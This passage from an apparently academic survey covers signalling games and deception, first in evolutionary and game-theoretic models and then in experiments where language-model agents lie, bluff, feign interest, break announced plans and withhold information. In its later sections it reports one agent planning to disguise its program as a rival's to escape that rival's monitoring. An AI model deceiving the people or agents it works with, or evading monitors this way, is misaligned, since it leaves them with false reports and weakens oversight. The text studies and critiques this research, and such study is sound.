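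A little mutation stops the cycling. Huttegger and colleagues model mutation as a steady pull towards equal shares, which here adds ε(1 − 2x) to the first replicator equation and ε(1 − 2y) to the second. With ε at 0.01, small swings shrink by about 22% per cycle until the messages carry no information. Exploration affects reinforcement learners similarly, so a learner that keeps exploring may settle into babbling where the plain replicator equation predicts endless cycling.

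### Information without common interest

With more than two states, the populations can change far less regularly. Huttegger and colleagues summarise Elliott Wagner's 2012 result on a signalling game with completely opposed interests. No equilibrium of the game is informative, but under the replicator equation the populations may not reach one. They move chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in the starting shares lead to very different behaviour later, and the amount of information in the messages varies along the way.

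Huttegger and colleagues, who include Wagner, attribute this to a strange attractor, a complicated pattern that draws in populations from different starting points. Wagner's own term, Hamiltonian chaos, fits better because the replicator equation conserves a quantity similar to the product above in zero-sum games of this kind. Populations that start with different values of that quantity therefore can't converge on the same pattern.

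But opposed preferences don't always make the game zero-sum. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) measured common interest as C, the share of pairs of the receiver's actions that both sides rank in the same order, averaged over the states. C is 1 if the two rankings match in every state and 0 if they are reversed in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 random games with three states and three actions for each of the ten possible values of C, and searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's actions depended on the state.

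The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C, but a few games had one even at C = 0. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| Receiver's action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

At equilibrium, the sender uses m₁ in state 1 and m₂ in state 3, and chooses between them with equal probability in state 2. The receiver answers m₁ with action 1. It answers m₂ with action 2 two thirds of the time and with action 3 otherwise. After m₁, the receiver would prefer action 3 if it knew the state was 1, but the state is 2 with probability one third, and action 3 would then earn it nothing. Action 1 earns 4.67 on average and action 3 earns 4, so the receiver chooses action 1 as a compromise.

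The mutual information between state and action is 0.67 bits, out of a possible 1.58. But neither side gains from it. The sender averages 3 and the receiver 3.33, the same as they would earn if the receiver ignored every message and always chose action 1. The receiver could therefore stop listening without lowering its payoff, which is why Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call the equilibrium very fragile. They don't claim that informative equilibria exist in games like Wagner's, where the payoffs always add up to a constant.

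Populations may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, ran the replicator equation on a similar set of random games, with 1,000 random starting points for each. The higher C was, the more often the populations ended up communicating. At C = 0, about 10,000 runs, at most 2% of the total, still showed communication at the end. None of these was approaching an informative equilibrium, and most were cycling.

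In one such cycle, the information stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. Senders always used m₁ in state 3 and sometimes in state 2. When they used it less in state 2, it became a better sign of state 3, and receivers switched to responding with an action that, in state 3, was good for receivers and bad for senders. That action was very good for senders in state 2, so they began using m₁ there more often. Receivers then switched back, about three time units behind the senders.

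Martínez and Godfrey-Smith describe this as the two sides taking turns exploiting each other. But some information stayed reliable throughout, because senders never used m₁ in state 1.

Adding mutation eliminated communication at C = 0 in every run. Distrust doesn't have to destroy the information in signals as long as both sides keep adapting, but that information is easily lost and may be worth nothing to the receiver on average.

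### A buyer who feigns interest

The strategies described so far spread only because they succeeded. An agent can also predict how the other side will interpret its behaviour and plan accordingly. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a shopping task in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. They also presented the work at a workshop as *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*.

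A shop has an apple at one end and an orange at the other. A buyer walks to one of them and earns the value it places on that fruit minus the distance. The seller sees this choice and knows the distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one, earning its value minus the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller earns what the buyer pays, so the buyer's first choice is a signal that can raise the price it pays later.

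Alon and colleagues built agents at successive levels of reasoning, where each agent assumes the other side is exactly one level below it. The table shows the case where the apple is one step away and the orange is nine steps away. For simplicity, it omits the small random errors they gave the buyers.

| Level | Agent | What it does | Information in the buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Naive buyer | Walks to the orange only if it values it above 9 | 0.47 bits |
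| 0 | Seller that trusts the choice | Charges 9 for the orange if the buyer chose it, 4.75 if not | – |
| 1 | Buyer that feigns interest | Always walks to the apple | 0 |
| 2 | Sceptical seller | Ignores a choice of the apple and charges 5 for each fruit | – |
| 3 | Buyer that expects scepticism | Still walks to the apple | 0 |

A buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. If it walks to the orange, it earns 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer and charges 9, so the buyer earns another 0.5, for a total of 1. If the buyer walks to the apple instead, it loses 0.5. But the seller then thinks the buyer probably prefers apples and lowers the price of the orange to 4.75, so the buyer earns 4.75 on the purchase and 4.25 in total.

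The sceptical seller knows about this trick, so it learns nothing from a choice of the nearby apple, which a level-1 buyer would make whatever it preferred. It still takes a distant choice as very strong evidence of preference. A level-3 buyer therefore has to keep feigning, because if it walked to the distant fruit it really wanted, the seller would charge a high price for it.

The buyer also has the most to hide when the two fruits are equally far away, because the naive buyer's choice is then most informative. It would carry 1 bit in the simplified version. Alon and colleagues report that the level-1 buyer's choices carried considerably less information than the naive buyer's, particularly when one fruit was close. The level-3 buyer's choices carried about as little, and slightly less at some distances. The researchers conclude that the benefits of deeper reasoning probably level off in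 tasks like this one.

Scepticism hardly helps the seller. In the simplified case, a trusting seller averages 5.41 against naive buyers but 4.99 against feigning ones, and becoming sceptical raises that second average only to 5. The seller can stop drawing false conclusions from the signal, but it can't recover the information that the buyer no longer reveals.

The buyer's reward has no term for deception or secrecy, unlike Alice's reward, to which Strouse and colleagues added an information penalty. However, Alon and colleagues' agents each started with a model of their opponent and used it to calculate the best plan, rather than discovering deception by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows that concealment follows from the payoffs and the ability to predict an observer, but not that a learner would acquire that ability.

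### Why a shallower receiver can't catch up

The trusting seller updates its beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule, yet no number of purchases would lead it to conclude that the buyer is feigning. Bayes' rule only moves probability between explanations the seller already considers, and all of them assume a naive buyer. To represent a buyer that reasons about the seller, the seller would need a model of the buyer that includes the buyer's model of the seller. It could move up to level 2, but it still couldn't represent a level-3 buyer. Each extra level also multiplies the computation required.

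*ℵ-IPOMDP* illustrates the problem using a twelve-round bargaining game. In each round, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver thinks the sender may be one of two selfish types, which raise their offers when refused, or a type that makes random offers. Refusing a random sender doesn't raise its later offers, so the best policy against one is to accept every offer.

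A sender that reasons one level deeper pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish type would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make ten low offers in a row as any other particular sequence, so the low offers don't rule out a random sender. The receiver continues to accept them, and the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

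### Noticing that something is wrong

The proposed defence lets the receiver detect behaviour that none of its models can explain, without understanding the deception. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type of sender it knows about and makes two checks. It compresses the observed offers with an ordinary file-compression program, because a suspiciously repetitive sequence shrinks more than random offers would. It also compares its total earnings with those in the simulations. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check.

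Once the receiver has ruled out every sender type it considers possible, it stops relying on its beliefs. In the bargaining game, it then refuses every further offer, which leaves both sides worse off. A sender that reasons more deeply than the receiver can predict this response, so the threat of refusal alone may change the sender's behaviour. In zero-sum games, the receiver instead switches to the policy with the best worst-case payoff.

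In the bargaining game, the deceptive sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some generous ones. With one group of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The receiver did not always earn more, though, since a threat that ends the bargaining can narrow the gap by making both sides poorer. Against the less demanding of two deceptive senders, the best settings doubled the receiver's earnings from 0.1 to 0.2 per round, but others cut them by more than half. Against the more demanding sender, only the loosest settings tested left the receiver with more than 0.1.

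The defence also helped an informed player in Zamir's repeated game, where one side knows the state and the other sees only its moves. A level-1 informed player misled a level-0 opponent with its first move and earned about 7 points per round more than its opponent on average. A level-2 opponent recognised the deception and won 2 points per round. When the informed player could detect that its opponent wasn't behaving as expected, it switched to its safe policy and both sides earned 0, though Zamir's partial revelation would have guaranteed the informed player an average of 1 per round.

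False alarms do lasting harm because the receiver never trusts a sender again after accusing it. A receiver that accepts everything from a genuinely random sender earns 0.5 per round on average. The defence reduced this to about 0.4 even at its loosest settings, and at the strictest settings the receiver almost always ended up accusing the random sender. No setting was best against all three senders. Stricter settings make deception harder but also make an honest partner more likely to fail a check by chance.

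A deceiver that knows the checks can also learn to deceive only as much as they allow, as the less demanding sender did. Its victim then loses less but may never discover the deception.

### What honest senders lose

A receiver that suspects everyone can hurt itself as well as honest senders. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates overly cautious agents that lose reward because they come to believe a straightforward partner is trying to trick them. But ignoring honest senders can be a receiver's best response if it cannot tell them from dishonest ones.

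Huttegger and colleagues give an example in which the state is high with probability 0.4 and low otherwise. The receiver earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver chooses the high action. If the receiver chooses the low action, the sender earns 0.8 when the state is low and 0 when it is high. If the receiver trusted the messages, a sender in the low state would gain by claiming that the state was high. At equilibrium the receiver therefore ignores all messages and chooses the low action.

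| Average earnings | Honest messages, believed | Messages ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Sender in the high state | 1 | 0 |
| Sender in the low state | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sender overall | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Receiver | 1 | 0.6 |

The sender is tempted to misreport in the low state, but it loses from the receiver's distrust only in the high state, when it would have told the truth. Receivers could prevent some of this loss if they could track each sender's reputation instead of distrusting a message no matter who sends it.

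Small populations may also recover from distrust without reputation. Huttegger and colleagues report that in a small population with strong selection and very rare mutations, where each individual plays both roles, honest and trusted signalling prevails 57% of the time, compared with 19% for all the equilibria combined. Moving from ignored messages to honest ones raises the sender's average payoff by 0.4, while moving from honesty to always claiming the high state raises it by only 0.12. The population therefore regains communication more readily than it loses it. This advantage shrinks as the population grows, and in very large populations the messages end up carrying no information.

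## Deception among language-model agents

The neural network agents described earlier started with random weights and had to learn by playing the game how messages could benefit them. Language-model agents start with a shared language and habits from earlier training. Their training text includes many examples of people bluffing, bargaining and exaggerating, and their developers have usually trained them further to be helpful and honest. When such an agent sends a false message, the cause may be its earlier training, the instructions in its prompt, or something it learned while playing.

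*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion and deception, traced systematic deception to prompts and to the rewards in a model's past training. When an agent lies helps to separate these causes from learning in the game. A lie in the first round can't come from experience of the game. If lies become more common later, the agent may have learned from its results, although its situation may also have changed. In most studies the model's weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts only by reading a record of earlier rounds. Only training that uses the game's own reward to update the weights is directly comparable to the reinforcement learning described earlier.

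*The Secret Agenda* (2025) shows that language models can lie in a game without learning to do so through play. The researchers placed 38 models from all the major families in a social deduction game, where players have hidden roles. They gave each model an invented history of six rounds, then put it in a position where lying would help it. Every model lied at least once. Renaming the political factions "snails" and "slugs" made no difference to the six models tested that way. Since no model had played the earlier rounds, the lies came from existing tendencies and the prompt. That every model lied at least once doesn't show that any of them lied often, because a model that lied in only 5% of trials would have a 92% chance of lying at least once in 50.

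### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither meets both conditions, so each can improve its chances by misstating its price or schedule. The client, played by GPT-4o, chooses a winner based on the bidders' statements, which it can't check. A second GPT-4o agent compares every statement with the bidder's true profile and counts the false claims. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two human experts on a sample of 50 sessions.

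Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the bidders. One version of the prompt explicitly permitted them to misrepresent themselves, while the other told them only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. Even with the second prompt, each model made a false claim before receiving any feedback in 84% to 94% of its sessions, so the models did not need to learn to lie in this game.

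Ying and colleagues then let each bidder read a session's transcript, the result and the client's feedback, work out why it had won or lost, and rewrite its own instructions. Each bidder revised its instructions only once, and the weights did not change. The table averages the results for the six models without permission to lie.

| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a false claim | 88% | 94% |
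| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to win by refining their lies. But the number of false claims rose by only about a tenth while wins rose sixfold, so more lying can't account for much of the improvement. The bidders may have told more convincing lies or written better proposals.

The win rates are also doubtful. The figures before revision come from a setting in which each bidder made a single proposal. The two bidders' win rates there add up to less than 10% on average, although the client had instructions to name one of them as the winner. The revision procedure describes sessions of five turns, so part of the increase in win rates may come from a change in format.

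Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace. One revision is too few to test this claim. Their clients never learned to distrust bidders, much like the frozen teammates that Blumenkamp and Prorok's defector exploited.

In a smaller comparison, three models, all permitted to lie, revised their instructions freely, with advice to be honest, or with advice to deceive. With advice to be honest, Gemini won every contract, and fewer of its turns contained false claims. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session under this advice, compared with about 3.7 when bidders revised freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as extra rhetorical effort needed to win honestly, but they define the measure as the number of false claims. The advice therefore seems to have concentrated the lies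 in fewer turns without reducing their number.

Ying and colleagues then tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time after being advised to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time after being advised to be honest. Ying and colleagues conclude that deceptive strategies transfer better to new situations, but ten scenarios and three models are a narrow basis for a general claim.

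### Announcing one action and taking another

An agent's private information can also be its own plan. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six well-known games with groups of five agents. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended action to the others in turn, and then chose an action. Afterwards it saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated how much it trusted each of the others. Its ratings appeared in its prompt for the next round.

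Shi and colleagues count an announcement as broken if the agent then acts differently. They call the break premeditated if the agent's private plan already differed from the announcement. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in the first and last rounds, for groups of five agents using the same model.

| Game | What an agent could gain by misleading others | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
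|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Others order cheap meals and help pay for its expensive one | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| Public Goods | Others contribute to a shared pool while it keeps its tokens | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Others catch fewer fish, leaving more for it | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
| El Farol Bar | Others stay away from a bar that is fun only when under half go | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
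| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone else bears the cost of volunteering | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
| Weakest Link | Very little, since everyone does best when all make full effort | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

Most of the high rates of broken announcements were already there in the first round, so they come from habit or the prompt. The prompt probably contributed. It described a strategic game and told each agent to maximise its own outcome. It also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which suggests that the two answers might differ. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had planned over 90% of the breaks in advance, but that figure may partly reflect how Shi and colleagues asked for the plan. They also caution that a written plan may not show what determined the agent's behaviour.

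Experience mostly made the agents' announcements more truthful, but it did not necessarily make the agents more cooperative. In Public Goods, each agent has five tokens to keep or contribute, and the pool grows by half before the agents share it equally. The GPT agents broke 97% of their announcements at first and 5% at the end. By then they were honestly announcing that they would contribute almost nothing, and they earned 5.03 tokens each, compared with the 5 they would have earned if nobody contributed. The Claude agents ended with 6.07 each, so they were cooperating to some extent as well as being honest.

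GPT showed the clearest increase in broken announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, but only 4.5% of the breaks were premeditated. An agent that offers to volunteer and then hears others offer too can raise its payoff by backing out. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT learned to exploit the other volunteers, which would mean it learned to take advantage of others' announcements more than to make false ones.

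Some false announcements served no obvious purpose. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive meal costs $8 and gives its diner $10 of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5. Switching to the expensive meal adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so each diner gains by ordering it. But if everyone orders it, each diner's enjoyment exceeds their share of the bill by only $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap meal.

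GPT agents usually announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, as these incentives would suggest. Llama agents did the reverse, announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, and earned $2.99 on average. Both behaviors count as deception if every broken announcement does. But the Llama agents' false announcements gave them no visible advantage over one another, so these announcements don't meet Fallis and Lewis's requirement that the sender keep sending the signal because it benefits from doing so.

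Llama agents fared worse with other models. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned an average of $0.82 per round, against $2.37 for each of the others. Among four Claude agents it earned $0.02, against $2.62. It tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced cheap meals, and it didn't learn to distrust them in ten rounds. However, pairs of Llama agents earned $2.85 more than the three GPT agents in their groups, so the disadvantage isn't a fixed property of the model.

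Some groups that mixed Claude and GPT stopped making false announcements. In the first round nearly all of these agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they announced the expensive meals truthfully, and their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Their payoff stayed at $2 throughout. Agents can stop lying without losing anything if nobody believes their announcements.

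In Weakest Link, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. Agents broke 13% of their announcements on average across the three models, compared with between 44% and 74% in the other games. This fits the prediction that shared interests favour honesty, but GPT broke 57% of its announcements in the first round and Llama broke 72%. Overstating effort carries no direct penalty in this game, because an agent that intends to choose a low effort loses nothing if its announcement encourages others to choose a higher one.

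### Declared attacks and a record of past lies

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies declarations of intent in a larger game. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, build industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource, and everyone loses if the resource runs out. Agents can attack neighbours to seize their industry. In the main conditions, each agent declares to its neighbours every turn whom, if anyone, it will attack in the next turn.

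Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did next. Without permission to lie, 44% of the declarations were false. This rose to 65% when the prompt said that lying was allowed. Most of the false declarations were bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack and did nothing, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Permission raised the share of diversions from 17% to 34%. In at most about 2% of declarations, agents promised peace and then attacked.

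The figure of 44% overstates deliberate lying because it includes every change of mind. An agent receives new information about its neighbours between declaring and acting, so an honest agent might call off an attack or find a better target. The effect of permission is better evidence of misreporting, since agents in both conditions had the same chance to change their minds. It shows that the prompt affects misreporting, but not that the agents learned to lie from the results of earlier turns.

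In some runs, Bhandary and colleagues also showed each agent a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. The summaries barely changed the overall rate of false declarations, although agents broke promises of peace even less often. Even so, groups that saw the summaries preserved more of the shared resource.

| Condition | Resource left, no record of truthfulness | Resource left, with a record |
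|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Permission to lie | 46% | 61% |

The resource was exhausted in 13% of runs without the record and in none with it. The record may have helped agents judge which declarations to believe or made them more cautious in general, and the outcomes are consistent with either explanation. Theories of reputation predict more honesty only if a bad record later harms the liar, and an agent that makes empty threats may lose little when its neighbours stop believing them.

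Finally, Bhandary and colleagues told every agent how much of the shared resource remained. At each of two starting levels, they ran the game five times with this disclosure and five times without it. Agents still lied in 65% to 70% of declarations, but they made more bluffs and fewer diversions. It makes sense that lying persisted, because the agents were lying about their intentions, which the state of the resource doesn't reveal. When the resource started out plentiful, disclosure also reduced the share that groups preserved from 73% to 57%. These detailed results are the opposite of what the paper's abstract concludes about depletion.

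### A role that calls for deceit

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 agents. Most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a spaceship. The others are impostors who try to kill the crewmates without being identified. When a player finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote on whether to eject someone. An impostor can hardly succeed without misleading the others, so the game shows how a model deceives when its role requires it, but not whether it would learn to deceive.

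Milkowski and Weninger used another language model, Gemini, to sort the deceptive language into three types. It classified 91.2% as equivocation (vague or evasive language), 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and left the rest unclassified. They conclude that the agents deceive through ambiguity more often than through outright lies, perhaps because safety training penalises false statements more than evasive ones.

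This conclusion is hard to trust because the coding scheme had no category for honest statements. In a separate analysis, 98% of what the agents said was directives, such as suggestions about where to look next. A coder forced to place a harmless suggestion in one of the three deceptive categories would probably choose equivocation. The 91.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the agents misled anyone, and it may greatly overstate their preference for vagueness.

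Equivocation also increased with the number of ejections in a game (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But a game with more ejections has more meetings, so its players make more statements of every kind. None of the three types predicted which side won.

### Why agents with the same goal might deceive

The experiments above described their games as strategic or competitive, asked for plans and announcements separately, or gave agents permission to deceive or a role that called for it. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed these cues. They gave GPT-5.4 agents their goals as a story and let them talk freely while gathering resources. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. The study collected 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round, and agents sent deceptive messages in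 all three kinds of group.

| Agents' goals | Deceptive messages |
|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% |
| Competitive | 21.65% |
| Mixed | 19.31% |

Here, agents with aligned goals misled one another more often than competitors did. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts the opposite, since a sender that shares the receiver's interests has no reason to mislead it.

Shi and colleagues found a gap in deception between aligned and competitive agents of 2.22 standard deviations when they counted it per opportunity, but only 0.65 when they counted it per message. Competitive agents withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources, and their silence may explain part of the drop. Counting per message corrects for how much the agents said, but not for what they left out. A competitive agent can stay silent when it has something to hide, so that only its more honest messages are counted.

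In 61% to 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception, the agent planned to withhold information and sent no deceptive message. Counting this concealment could reverse the ranking of aligned and competitive agents by how often they deceive. To take invented but plausible numbers, suppose aligned agents speak at 90 out of 100 opportunities and competitive agents at 40, and the competitive agents use a third of their 60 silences to hide something useful. At the reported rates, the aligned agents would send about 26 deceptive messages and the competitive agents about 9. Adding the 20 deceptive silences brings the competitive agents' total to 29.

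More than a quarter of the aligned agents' messages were deceptive, which silence among competitors doesn't explain. Their deception was mostly unplanned, with 4.23 impulsive rounds for every premeditated one, whereas competitive agents had 4.01 premeditated rounds for every impulsive one. Honest mistakes and promises that agents couldn't keep would produce the same pattern if the researchers counted them as deceptive. For instance, an agent might promise food to a teammate and then find the store empty.

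Fabrication was also two to seven times as common in late rounds as in early ones, as the settlement's resources ran down. Promises are harder to keep when supplies are short. Scarcity may also have given the agents a real conflict of interest, because agents who share the goal of saving a settlement can still disagree about who should go without. If so, the theory would no longer predict honesty.

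The false messages may also come from habit. A model trained to be helpful might reassure its teammates, or claim to have done more than it has, whether or not this serves its goal. Such a model would send more false messages in a friendly conversation than in a hostile one. The Llama agents' pointless announcements in the Diner's Dilemma suggest that models sometimes misreport without a strategic reason. Since the simulation used only GPT-5.4, the result could reflect a habit of that model. Repeating the simulation with several models, and checking whether false messages become more common when they benefit the sender, would help separate habit from incentive.

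The Weakest Link results suggest the opposite, since agents broke their announcements least often in the game where their interests were closest. Every agent had to make an announcement, so competitors in the other games couldn't improve their record by staying silent. This supports the idea that silence distorted the comparison between aligned and competitive agents, but it isn't decisive because the two studies also used different versions of GPT, and Weakest Link has exact payoffs while the resource simulation has a story.

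Other experiments found misleading messages outside openly adversarial games. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents at different levels of a hierarchy lied about whether they intended to cooperate. These lies don't necessarily conflict with the theory, because a cooperative setting can still reward an agent for letting others do the work. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) compares a manager agent's reviews of other agents with the resources it gives them. A mismatch makes the reviews a poor guide to the manager's decisions, but the researchers don't claim it shows intent to deceive.

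Agents can also withhold private information without any motive to hide it. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents shared the goal of choosing the better of two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that, when combined with the others', favoured the better one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

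The agents failed to share important facts, or shared them without persuading the others, even though no agent gained by hiding them. Anthropic compares this with human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows. It would be better evidence of strategic silence if agents withheld more when doing so benefited them, as in the mask experiment with negotiating agents.

Agents given conflicting tasks can send false signals without being told to deceive. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. One agent planned to make its version identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. The agent wrote this plan down, which is fairly direct evidence of intent, but a single example doesn't show how common such plans were.

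The evidence supports silence, mistakes and scarcity as explanations more than a preference for deceiving allies. The simulation shows that giving language-model agents a common goal is not enough to make their messages reliable. It doesn't refute the theory, which describes agents that choose messages for their effect on payoffs, because the simulation didn't train GPT-5.4 to choose messages that way.

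### Listeners that learn and senders that might

Anthropic tested how well Claude models notice a liar. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. Without warning to the listener, one scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so its false reports eventually contradicted those of honest scouts. At higher lying rates, route-choice accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models. The stronger model could apparently learn to distrust a source within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. Because the liar was scripted, it never adapted to the listener's distrust.

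Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) updated the agents' weights in *CONSCIENTIA*. In their simplified model of New York City, 150 blue agents try to reach their destinations, and 100 red agents try to talk them into passing billboards. Blue agents can't tell who is red. All the agents start as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

After each simulation, Sinha and colleagues labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable, had a larger model generate more, and trained the agents with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It scores a response y to a situation x by how much more likely the model has become to give it:

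r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. Training pushes the score above a baseline for desirable responses and below it for undesirable ones. Sinha and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times.

The share of blue agents that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, while the share that visited a billboard never fell below 70.7%. Yet blue agents rejected more than 90% of direct suggestions to visit one, even before training. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the red agents' influence was delayed or indirect. But they count every billboard visit, including those by agents that wandered there. Mean agreement among the language models they used to judge manipulation was also low. Comparing these results with a simulation without red agents would show how many visits came from persuasion.

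The red agents' assigned role was to manipulate, so the experiment provides more evidence about receivers than about the origin of deception. Abdulhai and colleagues also trained language models by reinforcement learning, but aimed to make their dialogue less deceptive.

In Li and colleagues' verbalised Bayesian persuasion, language models play the sender and receiver in situations such as writing and reading recommendation letters, while a game-solving algorithm searches for messages that benefit the sender. The misleading messages it finds follow from the payoffs. But Li and colleagues designed the search to find persuasive strategies and gave the sender the power to commit to one. The method therefore calculates how a sender could persuade, and does not show what a selfish agent would learn without the search or the power to commit.

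The table sorts the main experiments by what could have caused the deception they found.

| Experiment | Instructions about deception | What can change during play | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Agenda* | Hidden role that rewards lying | Nothing, since the history is invented | Habit and prompt |
| Ying and colleagues, bidding | None or permission, then advice in some versions | The agent's written instructions, once | Mostly habit and prompt, with one step of learning |
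| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | None, but separate questions about plan and announcement | The agent's record of earlier rounds | Habit and prompt at first, then learning from the record |
| Bhandary and colleagues, declared attacks | None or permission | The state of the game, and in some runs a record of truthfulness | Effects of permission, reputation and disclosure |
| Milkowski and Weninger, Among Us | Role that requires deceit | The agent's memory of the game | How a model deceives in an assigned role |
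| Shi and colleagues, resource gathering | None | The conversation and the remaining supplies | Habit and responses to scarcity |
| Sinha and colleagues, city navigation | Role that requires manipulation | The model's weights | How receivers learn |

None of these designs isolates deception that a language model learns from ordinary reward. To isolate it, researchers would measure how often a model misreports before training, then update its weights using only its own payoff in the game, with no mention of deception in the prompt. They would train one group of senders whose interests conflict with the receivers' and another whose interests match, and the receivers would have to keep learning too. If misreporting rose only in the first group, the difference in payoffs would be the likely cause, because both groups would have misreported equally often before training.

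## What makes honest signalling stable

Honest signalling is stable only if a sender that switches to false messages ends up worse off. The simplest way to ensure this is for the sender and receiver to share interests. A sender can also stay honest because false signals take a lot of effort or resources to send, because it will meet the receiver again, because the receiver can check its messages, or because it is rewarded for accurate reports. All of these protections can fail, and simple models show how strong they have to be.

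### Sharing the receiver's payoff

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender wants an action that is higher than the receiver's ideal by b. Suppose the sender also counts the receiver's loss, with a weight of r compared with its own. In state ω it now wants to minimise

(a − ω − b)² + r(a − ω)²

For a sender that gives the receiver's loss weight r, the best action is ω + b/(1 + r), so its effective bias falls from b to b/(1 + r). If the receiver gives the sender's loss the same weight, it aims for ω + rb/(1 + r) instead of ω. Their ideal actions then differ by b(1 − r)/(1 + r).

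The table shows the effect when b is 0.3, which is above the limit of 0.25 where only babbling remains.

| Weight r | Effective bias if only the sender cares | Maximum number of intervals | Effective bias if both care | Maximum number of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.171 | 2 | 0.043 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2 | 0 | No limit |

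A sender that cares about the receiver as much as itself still has half its original bias. Full disclosure also requires the receiver to care about the sender as much as itself. Designers of artificial agents can set how much each agent cares about the others (r) by giving it a share of their rewards. In biology, r corresponds to relatedness.

In games with only a few possible actions, partial sharing may have no effect. A false m₁ in the changed two-state game raises the sender's reward by 1 and lowers the receiver's by 1, so a sender with r = 0.9 still gains 0.1 by lying. In general, a lie stops benefiting the sender when r times the receiver's loss is at least as large as the sender's gain. Sharing rewards therefore stops the most harmful lies first, and lies that do the receiver little harm can persist until r is close to 1.

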